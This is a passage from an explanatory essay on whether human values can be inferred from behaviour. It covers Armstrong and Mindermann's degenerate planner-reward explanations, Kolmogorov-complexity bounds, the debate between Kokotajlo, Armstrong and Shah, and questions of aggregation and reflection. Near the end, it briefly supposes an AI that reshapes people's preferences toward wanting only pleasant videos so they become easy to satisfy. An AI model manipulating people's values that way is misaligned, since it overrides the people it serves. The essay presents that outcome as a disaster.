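For a single lunch, G is 2, with one meal worth 1 and the other −1. An AI that chose Ben's meal by tossing a coin would have an expected regret of at most 1, and it could not guarantee a lower expected regret however much it studied his behaviour.

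A conference reviewer of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* pointed out that Everitt and colleagues had proved essentially the same regret theorem in 2017, for agents that observe a corrupted reward. The reviewer thought the paper's main contribution was its claim about simplicity. Results like the regret theorem come from treating every possibility alike, including implausible planners. The standard remedy is to give simpler explanations more weight, for example by making the prior probability of a planner p and reward function R proportional to 2^(−K(p, R)).

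### Three explanations that nobody would accept

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three pairs they call degenerate, which fit any policy but give us no useful information about the person. For Ben, they look like this.

| Explanation | Reward for resolving on salad | Reward for resolving on cake | Reward for eating salad | Reward for eating cake | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak will | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Picks the highest reward, after adding 1.5 to cake at lunch |
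| Indifferent planner | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Follows π whatever the rewards are |
| Greedy planner | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Picks the highest reward |
| Greedy planner, negated twice | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Picks the lowest reward |

With the indifferent planner, Ben wants nothing and acts purely out of habit. With the greedy planner, he wants to do exactly what he does, which is to resolve to eat salad and then eat cake. In the last row, he hates everything he does and always chooses the worst option.

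An AI that tried to serve Ben's values would behave very differently under each explanation. If it accepted the weak-will explanation, it might hide the cake. If it accepted the indifferent planner, it would have no reason to do anything for him. If it accepted the greedy planner, it would leave his habits as they are, and if it accepted the double negation, it would make him resolve to eat cake and then eat salad.

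Any explanation can also be negated twice, including the intended one, meaning the one that people would judge reasonable. Define −p as the planner that reverses the sign of every reward before it plans, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

If we apply this to the weak-will explanation, Ben dislikes salad but his planner works against his wishes, so the AI would bring him more cake.

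### Why the degenerate pairs are nearly the simplest

The proof uses four operations, each of which turns one planner-reward pair into another.

- F₁ runs the planner on the reward to get a policy, then builds a planner that always returns this policy and adds a reward of zero.
- F₂ gets the policy in the same way, then builds a reward function that gives 1 for following it and 0 for anything else, and adds the greedy planner.
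- F₃ applies F₂ and then negates both parts.
- F₄ negates both parts of the original pair.

These operations take only a few lines of code in ordinary languages. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if none of them raises the complexity of any pair by more than c bits:

K(Fᵢ(p, R)) ≤ K(p, R) + c for every pair and every i.

The operations are fixed programs, so every universal language meets this condition for some c, and the definition matters only when c is small. Requiring a small c excludes languages like the earlier machine T. If T printed the intended pair on the input 0, that pair would take one bit, but the degenerate pairs would take about as many bits as on an ordinary machine, so c would have to be very large.

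Now let m be the complexity of the simplest pair compatible with π. Applying F₁ to this pair gives the indifferent planner with zero reward, so this degenerate pair has complexity at most m + c. It is also compatible with π, so its complexity can't be below m. Therefore

m ≤ K(indifferent planner, zero reward) ≤ m + c.

F₂ and F₃ give the same limits for the other two degenerate pairs. For example, if m is 10 million bits and c is 200, all three pairs have complexities between 10,000,000 and 10,000,200 bits.

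A similar proof shows that the complexities of any pair (p, R) and its double negation (−p, −R) differ by at most c. By F₄, K(−p, −R) is at most K(p, R) + c. Applying F₄ again returns the original pair, so K(p, R) is at most K(−p, −R) + c.

The prior's weights fall exponentially with complexity, so a difference of 200 bits reduces a pair's weight by a factor of about 10^60, even though 200 is tiny compared with 10 million. The proof that the degenerate pairs are among the simplest therefore doesn't show that Occam's razor would choose them, or even give them significant weight. The conference reviewer made a related complaint that the constant in the published version could be large, because it has to satisfy several inequalities at once, and asked for an upper limit.

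The double negation is a bigger problem, because its constant is probably very small. "Pick the lowest reward" is about as long as "pick the highest reward", and a list of rewards with the signs reversed is about as long as the original list. Even if a pair and its double negation differ by a few bits, we have no general reason to think the shorter one is right.

### Is the intended explanation much longer?

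These proofs don't rule out the intended pair being the simplest of all, but Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is far from the simplest. They can't prove this because nobody has a formal definition of a reasonable explanation, and they note that such a definition would probably solve the whole problem. They give three arguments instead.

The paper's first argument is that human irrationality is more complicated than it feels. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, an example of anchoring bias. A full planner has to specify the size of this effect for each person and product, and account for why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Irrationality isn't necessarily easy to program just because people recognise it easily, as they do faces.

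The second is that splitting behaviour into values and mistakes requires choices that the behaviour doesn't settle. Miller (1984) found systematic differences between American and Indian explanations of the same acts. Slovic and Tversky (1974) asked people about the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate a standard rule of rational choice. People disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even question order can change how people describe their own values. An explanation of Ben's behaviour therefore contains information about whoever produced it.

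The third is that philosophers and economists have long searched for a simple method without finding one. The most explicit attempt is the economic theory of revealed preference, which assumes that people want what they choose. But someone who fails to reach an achievable goal didn't necessarily want to fail.

We can make the disagreement more precise with a function that measures mistakes. In each state s, let

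b(s) = R(s, π(s)) − the highest reward available in s.

In the weak-will explanation, b is 0 in the morning and −1 at lunch, which is where Ben goes wrong. For the indifferent and greedy planners, b is 0 everywhere, and for the double negation of the greedy planner it is −1 everywhere. A short program can calculate both π and b from the intended pair. By the rule for describing two things together, it follows that

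K(intended pair) ≥ K(π) + K(b|π*) − a constant,

where π* is a shortest program for π. The last complexity, K(b|π*), is the number of bits needed to say which actions are mistakes, given that program. If this is large, the conjecture is true. The reviewer first objected that the paper had simply assumed it, then found the authors' explanation convincing and raised the paper's score.

The first argument doesn't show that this quantity is large. Anchoring affects what people do, so a program for π already has to reproduce its effects in every situation, for both chocolate and wine. The intended pair may be very complex, but so is the policy, and only the difference between their complexities matters.

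The second argument is better because it concerns information that may be missing from π. However, π includes everything a person would say when asked about their own mistakes. To use those answers, we must decide whom to ask, in what words and in what order, and whether to ask before or after the person has heard the arguments. If this took 100 yes-or-no choices, it would add only 100 bits.

### Would the same argument rule out physics?

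Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about the future of AI, replied that the intended pair might be the shortest way to generate the policy. If the shortest program for π works by running the intended planner on the intended reward, each degenerate pair is that program with extra code around it. A search that tried explanations in order of length would reach the intended pair first. Kokotajlo didn't believe this hypothesis, but he thought the three arguments had done little to refute it.

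He also thought that the same reasoning would imply that physicists cannot discover the laws of nature. Let C be the initial conditions of the universe, L its laws and E everything that ever happens, so that L(C) = E. One degenerate theory has empty initial conditions and a law that E happens. Another puts all of E into the initial conditions and has laws that do nothing. Both are only slightly longer than the shortest program for E. The true laws are complicated and include facts about what would have happened in other circumstances, and physicists have searched for them for centuries without finishing. Yet few people would conclude that Occam's razor is useless in physics.

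Armstrong answered that physicists want to predict what happens, including in experiments that nobody has run, which corresponds to finding π, not to splitting it. With unlimited data and computing power, physicists could finish their work, but someone who knew π perfectly would still have to decide which parts of it were mistakes. Kokotajlo disagreed, because physicists also separate laws from conditions to answer hypothetical questions, such as whether anyone would have launched nuclear missiles if somebody had posted the launch codes online. If a theory's only law is that E happens, changing the initial conditions changes nothing, so posting the codes would seem harmless.

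Armstrong's position seems stronger here, for a reason that has little to do with complexity. Physicists can apply the same laws to many different starting conditions, which quickly rules out any law that ignores its input. Nobody can test Ben's planner this way, because that would require giving him a new reward function while leaving the planner unchanged.

Kokotajlo also argued that if Occam's razor can't distinguish a pair from its double negation, it should fail in every other subject too. Physics does contain such ambiguities. Physicists call the electron's charge negative by convention, and reversing the sign of every charge would leave their predictions unchanged. The ambiguity is harmless in physics because physicists use the whole theory, so the signs cancel. An AI designed to satisfy Ben's values keeps R and discards p, so the signs no longer cancel, and it may pursue the opposite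 of what he wants.

Armstrong argued that the intended pair must be longer than the policy by comparing them to two zip files. The first file unpacks to one image, which stands for the policy. The second unpacks to the same image and another large, complicated one, which stands for the facts about bias. If the second image is at least partly independent of the first, the second file has to be larger. Kokotajlo replied that this assumes the conclusion, because on his hypothesis the second file is hardly larger than the first.

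Armstrong had estimated the difference in a footnote. Let A be the shortest program that generates the policy, and let B be the shortest that generates both the policy and the facts about bias. If n programs no longer than B generate the policy, then log n bits are enough to pick out B. If there are 1,000 such programs, this takes about 10 bits. But by a standard result, n can't be much larger than 2^(|B| − |A|), so log n is small whenever B is only slightly longer than A. The footnote is correct, but it can't be used to work out how much longer B is.

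Armstrong accepted that there might be a simple way to derive the biases from the policy, but took the failure to find one as evidence that none exists. This evidence is weak, because a short method can be too slow for anyone to use. If Kokotajlo's hypothesis is true, one very short method is to run all programs of length |A| side by side, take the first one that outputs π, and read the planner and the reward from it. If |A| is 10 million, writing that number takes 24 bits and the rest of the method needs only a small amount of code, but nobody could finish the search.

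Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave a better reason to doubt the hypothesis. He said he would be astonished if people had a reward in their heads that they were trying to maximise. The shortest program for Ben's behaviour might simulate a mix of habits, cravings and rules of thumb, with no part that corresponds to his reward. The intended pair would then need extra code to interpret them. Shah also argued that if N ways of splitting the behaviour are about equally complex, the chance that the right one is also the simplest is about 1/N. Kokotajlo answered that adding pointless complications to a good theory can produce many others of similar complexity, but a search by length still reaches the plain version first.

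Kokotajlo's answer works for explanations that add complications to the intended pair, but not for explanations built without it. He also expected a mature science of the mind to describe many components, and expected people to then argue about which to count as the reward.

The theorems still hold after this exchange, but the conjecture that the intended pair is much more complex remains unproven. The paper's conclusion doesn't depend on a gap that large. A difference of only 100 bits is enough for the prior to overwhelmingly favour the shorter pair, whether that is the intended pair or a degenerate one. Differences of that size can depend on the programming language, so Occam's razor might work in one reasonable language and fail in another.

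### Adding obvious constraints

A commenter on Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* suggested that a few obvious facts would eliminate the bad explanations. That morning, the commenter had picked up a knife and made a sandwich, but could have stabbed themselves instead. Anti-rational explanations imply that the commenter wanted to be stabbed, so on this argument we can discard them.

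Armstrong agreed that any particular reward function is easy to reject, but said that very many others would remain, a lot of them simpler than the right one. Adding facts until only the right one is left would amount to writing the reward function by hand. The sandwich example also relies on knowing that people don't want to be stabbed. That assumption is excellent, but it is about values and doesn't come from the observed behaviour.

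General constraints on complexity do no better. Penalising slow programs doesn't eliminate the indifferent planner, because it runs about as fast as the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs but allow mixtures of them. For example, Ben could be indifferent in the morning and greedy at lunch.

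Looking inside the person's head might help. In an example from the appendix to their paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has to call or fold. Her cards suggest she will win, but Bob's confident behaviour suggests she will lose. She calls. If she wants money, she may have looked at her cards and judged her chance of winning to be above 50 per cent. If she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him, she may have looked at his behaviour and judged it to be below 50 per cent. In this situation the two reward functions are exact opposites but lead to the same action. The algorithms are different, so anyone who could read them could tell which one she was using.

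However, the reader would have to know that a variable called "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning. Brains don't have labelled variables, so someone has to work out what each part represents.

Knowing the whole algorithm may not be enough either. Armstrong describes a simple agent that repeatedly presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, then presses a second button until the outsider flips the switch back. Perhaps the agent likes the first button and the switch overrides its wishes. Perhaps it likes the second and the switch frees it from a constraint. Or perhaps the switch changes what it likes. The algorithm contains nothing else, so reading it more closely can't show which explanation is true.

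### What recent results can identify

Newer work on inferring preferences defines the limits more exactly and identifies conditions under which the inference succeeds. Even perfectly rational behaviour leaves some ambiguity about the reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a theorem that an expert's behaviour identifies the reward only up to potential shaping, the kind of change that made the traveller seem to like stations.

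Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey the methods that economists and computer scientists use to infer preferences from choices. They count the unknowns in a model where the agent's rewards, beliefs and patience are all uncertain. With two states and two actions, as in Ben's case, the policy supplies two numbers, the probabilities of choosing cake in each state, but the model has 11 parameters. They also give a formula for a reward that fits any behaviour perfectly:

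r(s, a) = log π(a|s),

where π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. If Ben eats cake on nine days out of ten, his reward for cake is log 0.9 and his reward for salad is log 0.1. This is the greedy planner's reward again, in a form that uses probabilities. It reproduces what Ben does now, but it can give wrong predictions when his circumstances change.

To recover the true reward, economists often assume that they know the reward of one action in every state. Rawat and Rust also report a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that observing an agent in two sufficiently different environments fixes the reward up to a constant. The proof relies on an assumption about how the agent turns rewards into actions. Without that assumption, a planner that ignores rewards could produce the observed policy in both environments.

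Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study people who misperceive their own experiences. Suppose that one café serves a good meal 40 per cent of the time and another 80 per cent, and that a biased customer remembers half of all bad meals as good. The customer comes to believe that the cafés serve good meals 70 and 90 per cent of the time. An unbiased customer would choose in the same way if those were the true figures. Biechy and colleagues prove that if both customers start with the same beliefs and choose by the same rule, an observer who sees only their choices cannot tell them apart, however long the record.

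*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) states a general version of this limit and relates it to Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. It considers two possible worlds that produce the same records but call for different actions. Any method that chooses from the records has the same probability of picking a given action in both worlds. Its probabilities of being right in the two worlds therefore add up to at most 1, so it is wrong at least half the time in at least one of them. Experiments, reliable statements of preference or justified assumptions can remove the difficulty, but more records of the same kind can't.

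Biechy and colleagues show how an experiment can reveal confirmation bias. A customer with this bias discounts bad meals from a café they already trust. If an observer arranges a long run of bad meals there, an unbiased customer learns to go elsewhere, while a biased and sufficiently confident one keeps coming back. A finite run is enough to tell them apart as reliably as the observer wants. But this works because the model allows only two kinds of customer. Someone who returned out of loyalty to the owner would look just like the biased customer, although they had made no mistake. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether watching without intervening could ever reveal the bias.

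Other methods assume a particular form of irrationality. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) models each choice as the result of two mental systems working at once, one of which deliberates. Choices between two options aren't enough to separate the systems, but adding choices among three is enough to recover the deliberating system's ranking. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses language models' decisions in repeated games to estimate their preferences and how their decisions depart from those preferences. It assumes a formula for each and a prior distribution over each formula's parameters.

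*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) takes a more cautious approach. It considers all the accounts of an agent's beliefs and rewards that fit the evidence, rather than choosing one, and examines which actions remain possible in a new situation. This may be enough for some safety decisions, but it doesn't identify a single reward function whose complexity anyone could measure.

The successful methods all exclude most planners before using any data. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as wanting something and what counts as a mistake. They think people share many of them, which would explain why most of us agree about Ben.

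### How complex is the reward?

Suppose a person's policy has a complexity of 10 million bits. If we explain it with the indifferent planner, the reward is zero everywhere and takes only a few bits to describe, while the planner takes about 10 million. If we use the greedy planner, the planner takes only a few bits and the reward takes about 10 million, because the reward contains a copy of the policy. The indifferent planner would produce the same behaviour even if we combined it with a table of a billion random rewards.

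As with an ideal agent, the complexity of the behaviour, K(π), can exceed the total complexity of the planner and the reward, K(p) + K(R), by at most a constant. So if the behaviour is complex, the planner and the reward can't both be simple, but this doesn't determine how the complexity is divided between them.

The division is also uncertain for explanations that people take seriously. Suppose that describing the human craving for sugar takes 20,000 bits. Those bits belong to R if the craving is one of Ben's values, but to p if it is a weakness that stops him from acting on his values. In the second case, his values are 20,000 bits simpler. The same question applies to each of Yudkowsky's thousand shards of desire. Someone who counts them all as values will find human values complex, while someone who counts most of them as biases might be left with a fairly short list.

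These two people could agree on every fact about human behaviour and on the length of the shortest program that reproduces it. They would still disagree about which impulses an AI should help people act on. Until someone decides that, K(V) has no definite value, even if the programming language is fixed.

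## Whose values are meant, and before or after reflection?

Even if everyone agreed about which of Ben's impulses count as his values, "human values" could still mean what he wants now, what he has in common with everyone else, some average of what all people want, or what people would want if they had thought about it for much longer. Writers on the thesis have meant several of these. Yudkowsky's remark about finite brains concerns one person's judgements, Frankena's list collects things that many cultures value, and coherent extrapolated volition starts from the whole of humanity.

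### One person, everyone, or the overlap

Let V₁, V₂, …, Vₙ be the values of n people. A program can contain a shortest program for each person and run them one after another, so

K(V₁, …, Vₙ) ≤ K(V₁) + … + K(Vₙ) + K(n) + a constant.

This holds for the prefix version of Kolmogorov complexity. *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) applies the plain version to groups that vote repeatedly. The plain version adds small logarithmic terms.

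People's values also overlap. Let S be the content they share, such as what a person, a promise or a pain is. The program needs S only once:

K(V₁, …, Vₙ) ≤ K(S) + K(V₁|S) + … + K(Vₙ|S) + K(n) + a constant.

Suppose that S, the shared part, takes 10 million bits and that each person adds 10,000 bits of their own. One person's values take about 10 million bits. A list of the values of all 8 billion people takes up to 80 trillion bits, compared with about 80,000 trillion if the program repeated S for each person. Individual differences make up about a thousandth of the description of one person's values but nearly all of the list.

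A joint description of two people's values can't be much shorter than a description of one person's values followed by a description of the other's given the first. Bauwens and colleagues recall a proof of this by counting. Suppose that the shortest program for both people's values, x and y, takes n bits. Fewer than 2^(n+1) pairs of strings have complexity at most n. If x occurs in about 2^m of those pairs, m bits are enough to say which of them contains y. No more than about 2^(n−m+1) strings can occur that often, so about n − m bits are enough to pick out x. The bits for x and the bits for y given x therefore add up to n, apart from small terms. On the machine that Bauwens and colleagues construct, those terms come to about 154 bits for a pair that takes 20 million bits.

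The overlap between people's values can be far simpler than any one person's values. For example, 20 of the coin-tossing judges would each need a table of about a million bits. The chance that all 20 approve of a given situation is 1 in 2^20, so on average they all approve of just one of the 2^20 situations, and about 20 bits are enough to identify it.

The overlap can also be more complex than any one member's values. Suppose a canteen can cook a million dishes, and each of 1,000 diners objects to a different dish and accepts the rest. Describing one diner's tastes takes about 20 bits. Describing the set of dishes that nobody objects to typically takes about 11,400 bits, because a program has to specify 1,000 unrelated dishes to exclude. Evidence that people everywhere care about similar things therefore doesn't settle whether their common values are simple.

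An aggregate combines everyone's values instead of keeping only what they agree on. The usual formula comes from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, apply to AI. Suppose that every person and the AI satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, that everyone has the same beliefs, and that the AI prefers whatever all people prefer. Then its utility function must be a weighted sum:

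W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ.

Equal weights take almost no bits to specify, but a separate 8-bit weight for each of 8 billion people could take 64 billion. The sum W can be very simple, because if two people want exactly opposite things, their utilities cancel and W is zero everywhere. With equal weights, one person among 8 billion barely changes the average. If individual quirks are unrelated, an average to three decimal places might therefore contain little except what people's values have in common, though an average to 20 decimal places could contain traces of everyone.

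Some writers reject aggregation altogether. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that even coherent preferences often lead societies into dysfunction, and that AI should instead aim for competence within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. These limits take few words to name, but lawfulness refers to whole bodies of law, which an AI would have to contain if it couldn't look them up.

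### Would people keep their complex values?

Wei Dai argued in *What's wrong with simplicity of value?* (2011) that the many desires evolution gave people show only that their present dispositions are complex. Their actual values might be those they would endorse in reflective equilibrium, which people reach by adjusting their principles and their judgements about cases until the two agree. Much of what people now seem to value could be mere behaviour that they would give up in the process.

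Boredom shows how this might happen. A commenter had offered it as something people would surely keep. Dai felt bored at times, but he sometimes wished he didn't, and he saw no clear reason to turn the feeling into a preference about the future. He thought people have to build preferences out of their intuitions, so they need a reason to include boredom but not to leave it out.

Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong contributor, replied that very few of all possible values are simple. People would have simple values only if something had built them cleanly around an explicit goal, but human brains are full of accidental detail. He compared expecting all that data to reduce to a simple summary to expecting the air in a room to collect in one corner in a regular grid.

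Dai answered that much of the detail may be irrelevant. Some people with Tourette's syndrome swear involuntarily, and some people get addicted to gambling more easily than others, but hardly anyone would call these facts part of their values. So Nesov needed a further argument that much of the detail matters, even to people who would discard it on reflection. Nesov said his point was about where to start. Simplicity is rare, he argued, so anyone who claims it needs strong evidence. A third commenter asked why simplicity should be rare, given that much of mathematics is simple.

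Nesov's argument resembles Arbital's counting argument and has the same weakness, because reflection doesn't pick values at random. How much detail survives also depends on what we extract. A brain holds a vast amount of data, but one bit is enough to record whether its owner is left-handed.

Still, the thesis can hold even if reflection removes most of the detail. If someone's present dispositions take 10 million bits, reflection would have to remove more than 99.9 per cent of them to get below Arbital's illustrative figure of 8,000 bits. Dropping bad habits one at a time is unlikely to do that. Adopting one principle and overruling every intuition that conflicts with it could, and some utilitarians think they should do this. So Dai's possibility is serious for people who would replace their intuitions with a theory, but much less so for people who would only make small corrections to them.

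Even a single principle may take many bits to state. One commenter listed questions that a utilitarian must answer, such as whether two identical copies of a mind count twice, whether storing a bigger number in a computer's memory can make a program's pleasure more valuable, and how to compare infinite worlds. Dai replied that such questions would make all values complex, so they don't show that human values are much more complex than a pleasure maximiser's. He accepted that they might still show that people are unlikely to get values right by writing them out by hand.

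### Which kind of reflection?

Let P be a complete description of a person now, E the experiences and arguments they meet while reflecting, and F the procedure they follow. If F is a program that produces their reflective values R, then

K(R) ≤ K(P) + K(F) + K(E) + a constant.

Reflection can therefore add only as much complexity as the procedure and the experiences contain. Nothing similar limits how much it can remove, because F could ignore P and always return "maximise pleasure".

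The choice of F matters because people might reach different values through reflection. A commenter told Dai that he would begin by strengthening his safeguards against simplifying his values, while Dai would begin by weakening his. Another thought that a wish for varied experiences or for the safety of loved ones would tend to survive reflection, because someone who has such a wish also wants to keep it. Dai agreed that a reflective equilibrium may be neither unique nor well defined, but he was using it only as an example of what "actual values" might mean, to show that the evolutionary argument doesn't cover every meaning.

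The order of experiences could matter too. *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* describes hypothetical simulations in which copies of a person read the philosophers Derek Parfit or Peter Singer before or after LessWrong. Specifying the order of 100 books takes only about 525 bits, so this adds little to the upper limit on K(R). But if one order led the reader to a single principle and another led to a long list of values, the order could determine whether the reader's values counted as complex.

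Philosophers also disagree about which judgements should go into the procedure. John Rawls, who made reflective equilibrium famous, wanted to leave out judgements that people make without confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* reports the objection that excluding some of people's moral judgements at the start may defeat the purpose if the aim is to describe their moral capacity. Low confidence makes a judgement likely to be rejected later, but isn't a reason to ignore it. A strict filter could remove much of the complexity of people's values before they begin to reflect.

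Arbital concedes that nobody can settle the thesis without a metaethics, a theory of what makes something valuable. Such a theory is needed to define V as well as to assess the evidence about it. If "valuable" means "what people now want", V has all the detail of their present dispositions. If it means "what they would endorse on reflection", K(V) depends on F. If moral truths hold regardless of what anyone thinks, K(V) could be low even if every human has complicated desires.

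In practice, uncertainty about V may matter more than its complexity. One commenter on Arbital's article asked whether what we want is so simple and certain that we could soon commit irrevocably to a specification. He thought it would not be, even if everyone were sure that they wanted only as much diamond as possible. A commenter on Dai's post similarly argued that if values are simple but nobody knows it, people can give an AI only their own complicated uncertainty. Dai replied that simple values would at least give people a chance of finding the answer within decades and writing it down.

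### Can conflicting values have a length?

There may be no consistent ranking of outcomes to measure, whether for one person or for everyone. *The Specification Trap* (2025) follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that basic values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite empirical work finding that people have gaps in their preferences, like the student who couldn't choose between music and medicine.

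In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley uses results from population ethics to argue that AI systems making high-stakes decisions shouldn't have a complete ranking. One of these results, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, shows that four principles most people find attractive conflict. We can illustrate this by giving each person a welfare score, where 100 is an excellent life and 1 to 3 are lives barely worth living.

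1. World A contains a million people at 100. World B contains the same people at 101, plus an enormous crowd at 1. Making everyone better off and adding lives worth living doesn't make things worse, so B is at least as good as A.
2. World C has as many people as B, all at 2. If the crowd is large enough, equality makes C at least as good as B.
3. World D has the same number of people, all at 3. Everyone is better off, so D is better than C.
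4. Some world of excellent lives is at least as good as any world of lives barely worth living. If A is such a world, A is at least as good as D.

So D is better than C, C is at least as good as B, B is at least as good as A, and A is at least as good as D. No ranking can satisfy all four principles.

Eckersley considers two responses. The first is to let some worlds be incomparable. At least two of the four comparisons must then be left open, because any three would settle the fourth. The second is to spread probability over several complete rankings. Every ranking violates at least one of the four principles, so the probabilities of violating each one add up to at least 1, and at least one principle has a 25 per cent or greater chance of being violated. For a loop of k comparisons, that minimum is 1/k.

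These results count against a single ranking, but they don't make complexity meaningless. A program can output "neither is better" for some pairs, and the definition of K allows its outputs to form loops. A set of rankings, or a probability for each ranking, also has a shortest program if any program can generate it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are right that an explicit list of comparisons between possible histories of the universe would be enormous, but, as with Heylighen's huge tables, the program that generates it could be short.

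Allowing gaps can even make values simpler. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, uses a model by Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz in which two options are incommensurable if a person could permissibly prefer either. Wang's example is a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, or Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture. Suppose that Lisbon scores 8 for cheapness and 4 for architecture, and Barcelona the reverse. If cheapness has weight w and architecture has weight 1 − w, the totals are

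Lisbon: 4 + 4w

Barcelona: 8 − 4w.

Lisbon is better if w is above 0.5. If any weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is permissible, neither city is better overall. They aren't equally good either, because a small improvement to Lisbon wouldn't make it better overall. Raising its score for cheapness to 8.5 lowers the tipping point only to about 0.47, so permissible weights below that still favour the other city. Recording the two ends of the range at 7 bits each takes about 14 bits. Recording a single weight to 20 binary places would take 20 bits, but the traveller never chose a weight that precisely.

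Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing people's preferences with norms for particular roles, such as what a good assistant does. Wang objects that these norms can conflict in the same way preferences do. We would then be measuring something different, and perhaps simpler, but the norms wouldn't guarantee a complete ranking.

Ordinary methods of collecting preferences hide the gaps in them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that the data used to align AI generally come from people who had to pick one of two options and couldn't call them incomparable. If someone answers 1,000 such questions by tossing a coin, the answers add about 1,000 bits to the record. Anyone who used that record to measure the complexity of the person's values would overestimate it.

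Change over time is harder to handle, because each version of a person's values has its own complexity. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises current training methods for treating preferences as fixed and the same for everyone. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that a person's preferences have several layers, from momentary wants to long-term commitments, and that it is unclear which layer should have authority. It also argues that people partly form their preferences while interacting with AI systems. If an AI gradually persuaded everyone to want nothing except pleasant videos, human values would become much simpler and the AI could satisfy them easily. Most people today would consider that a disaster, but they would be judging the new values by the old ones.
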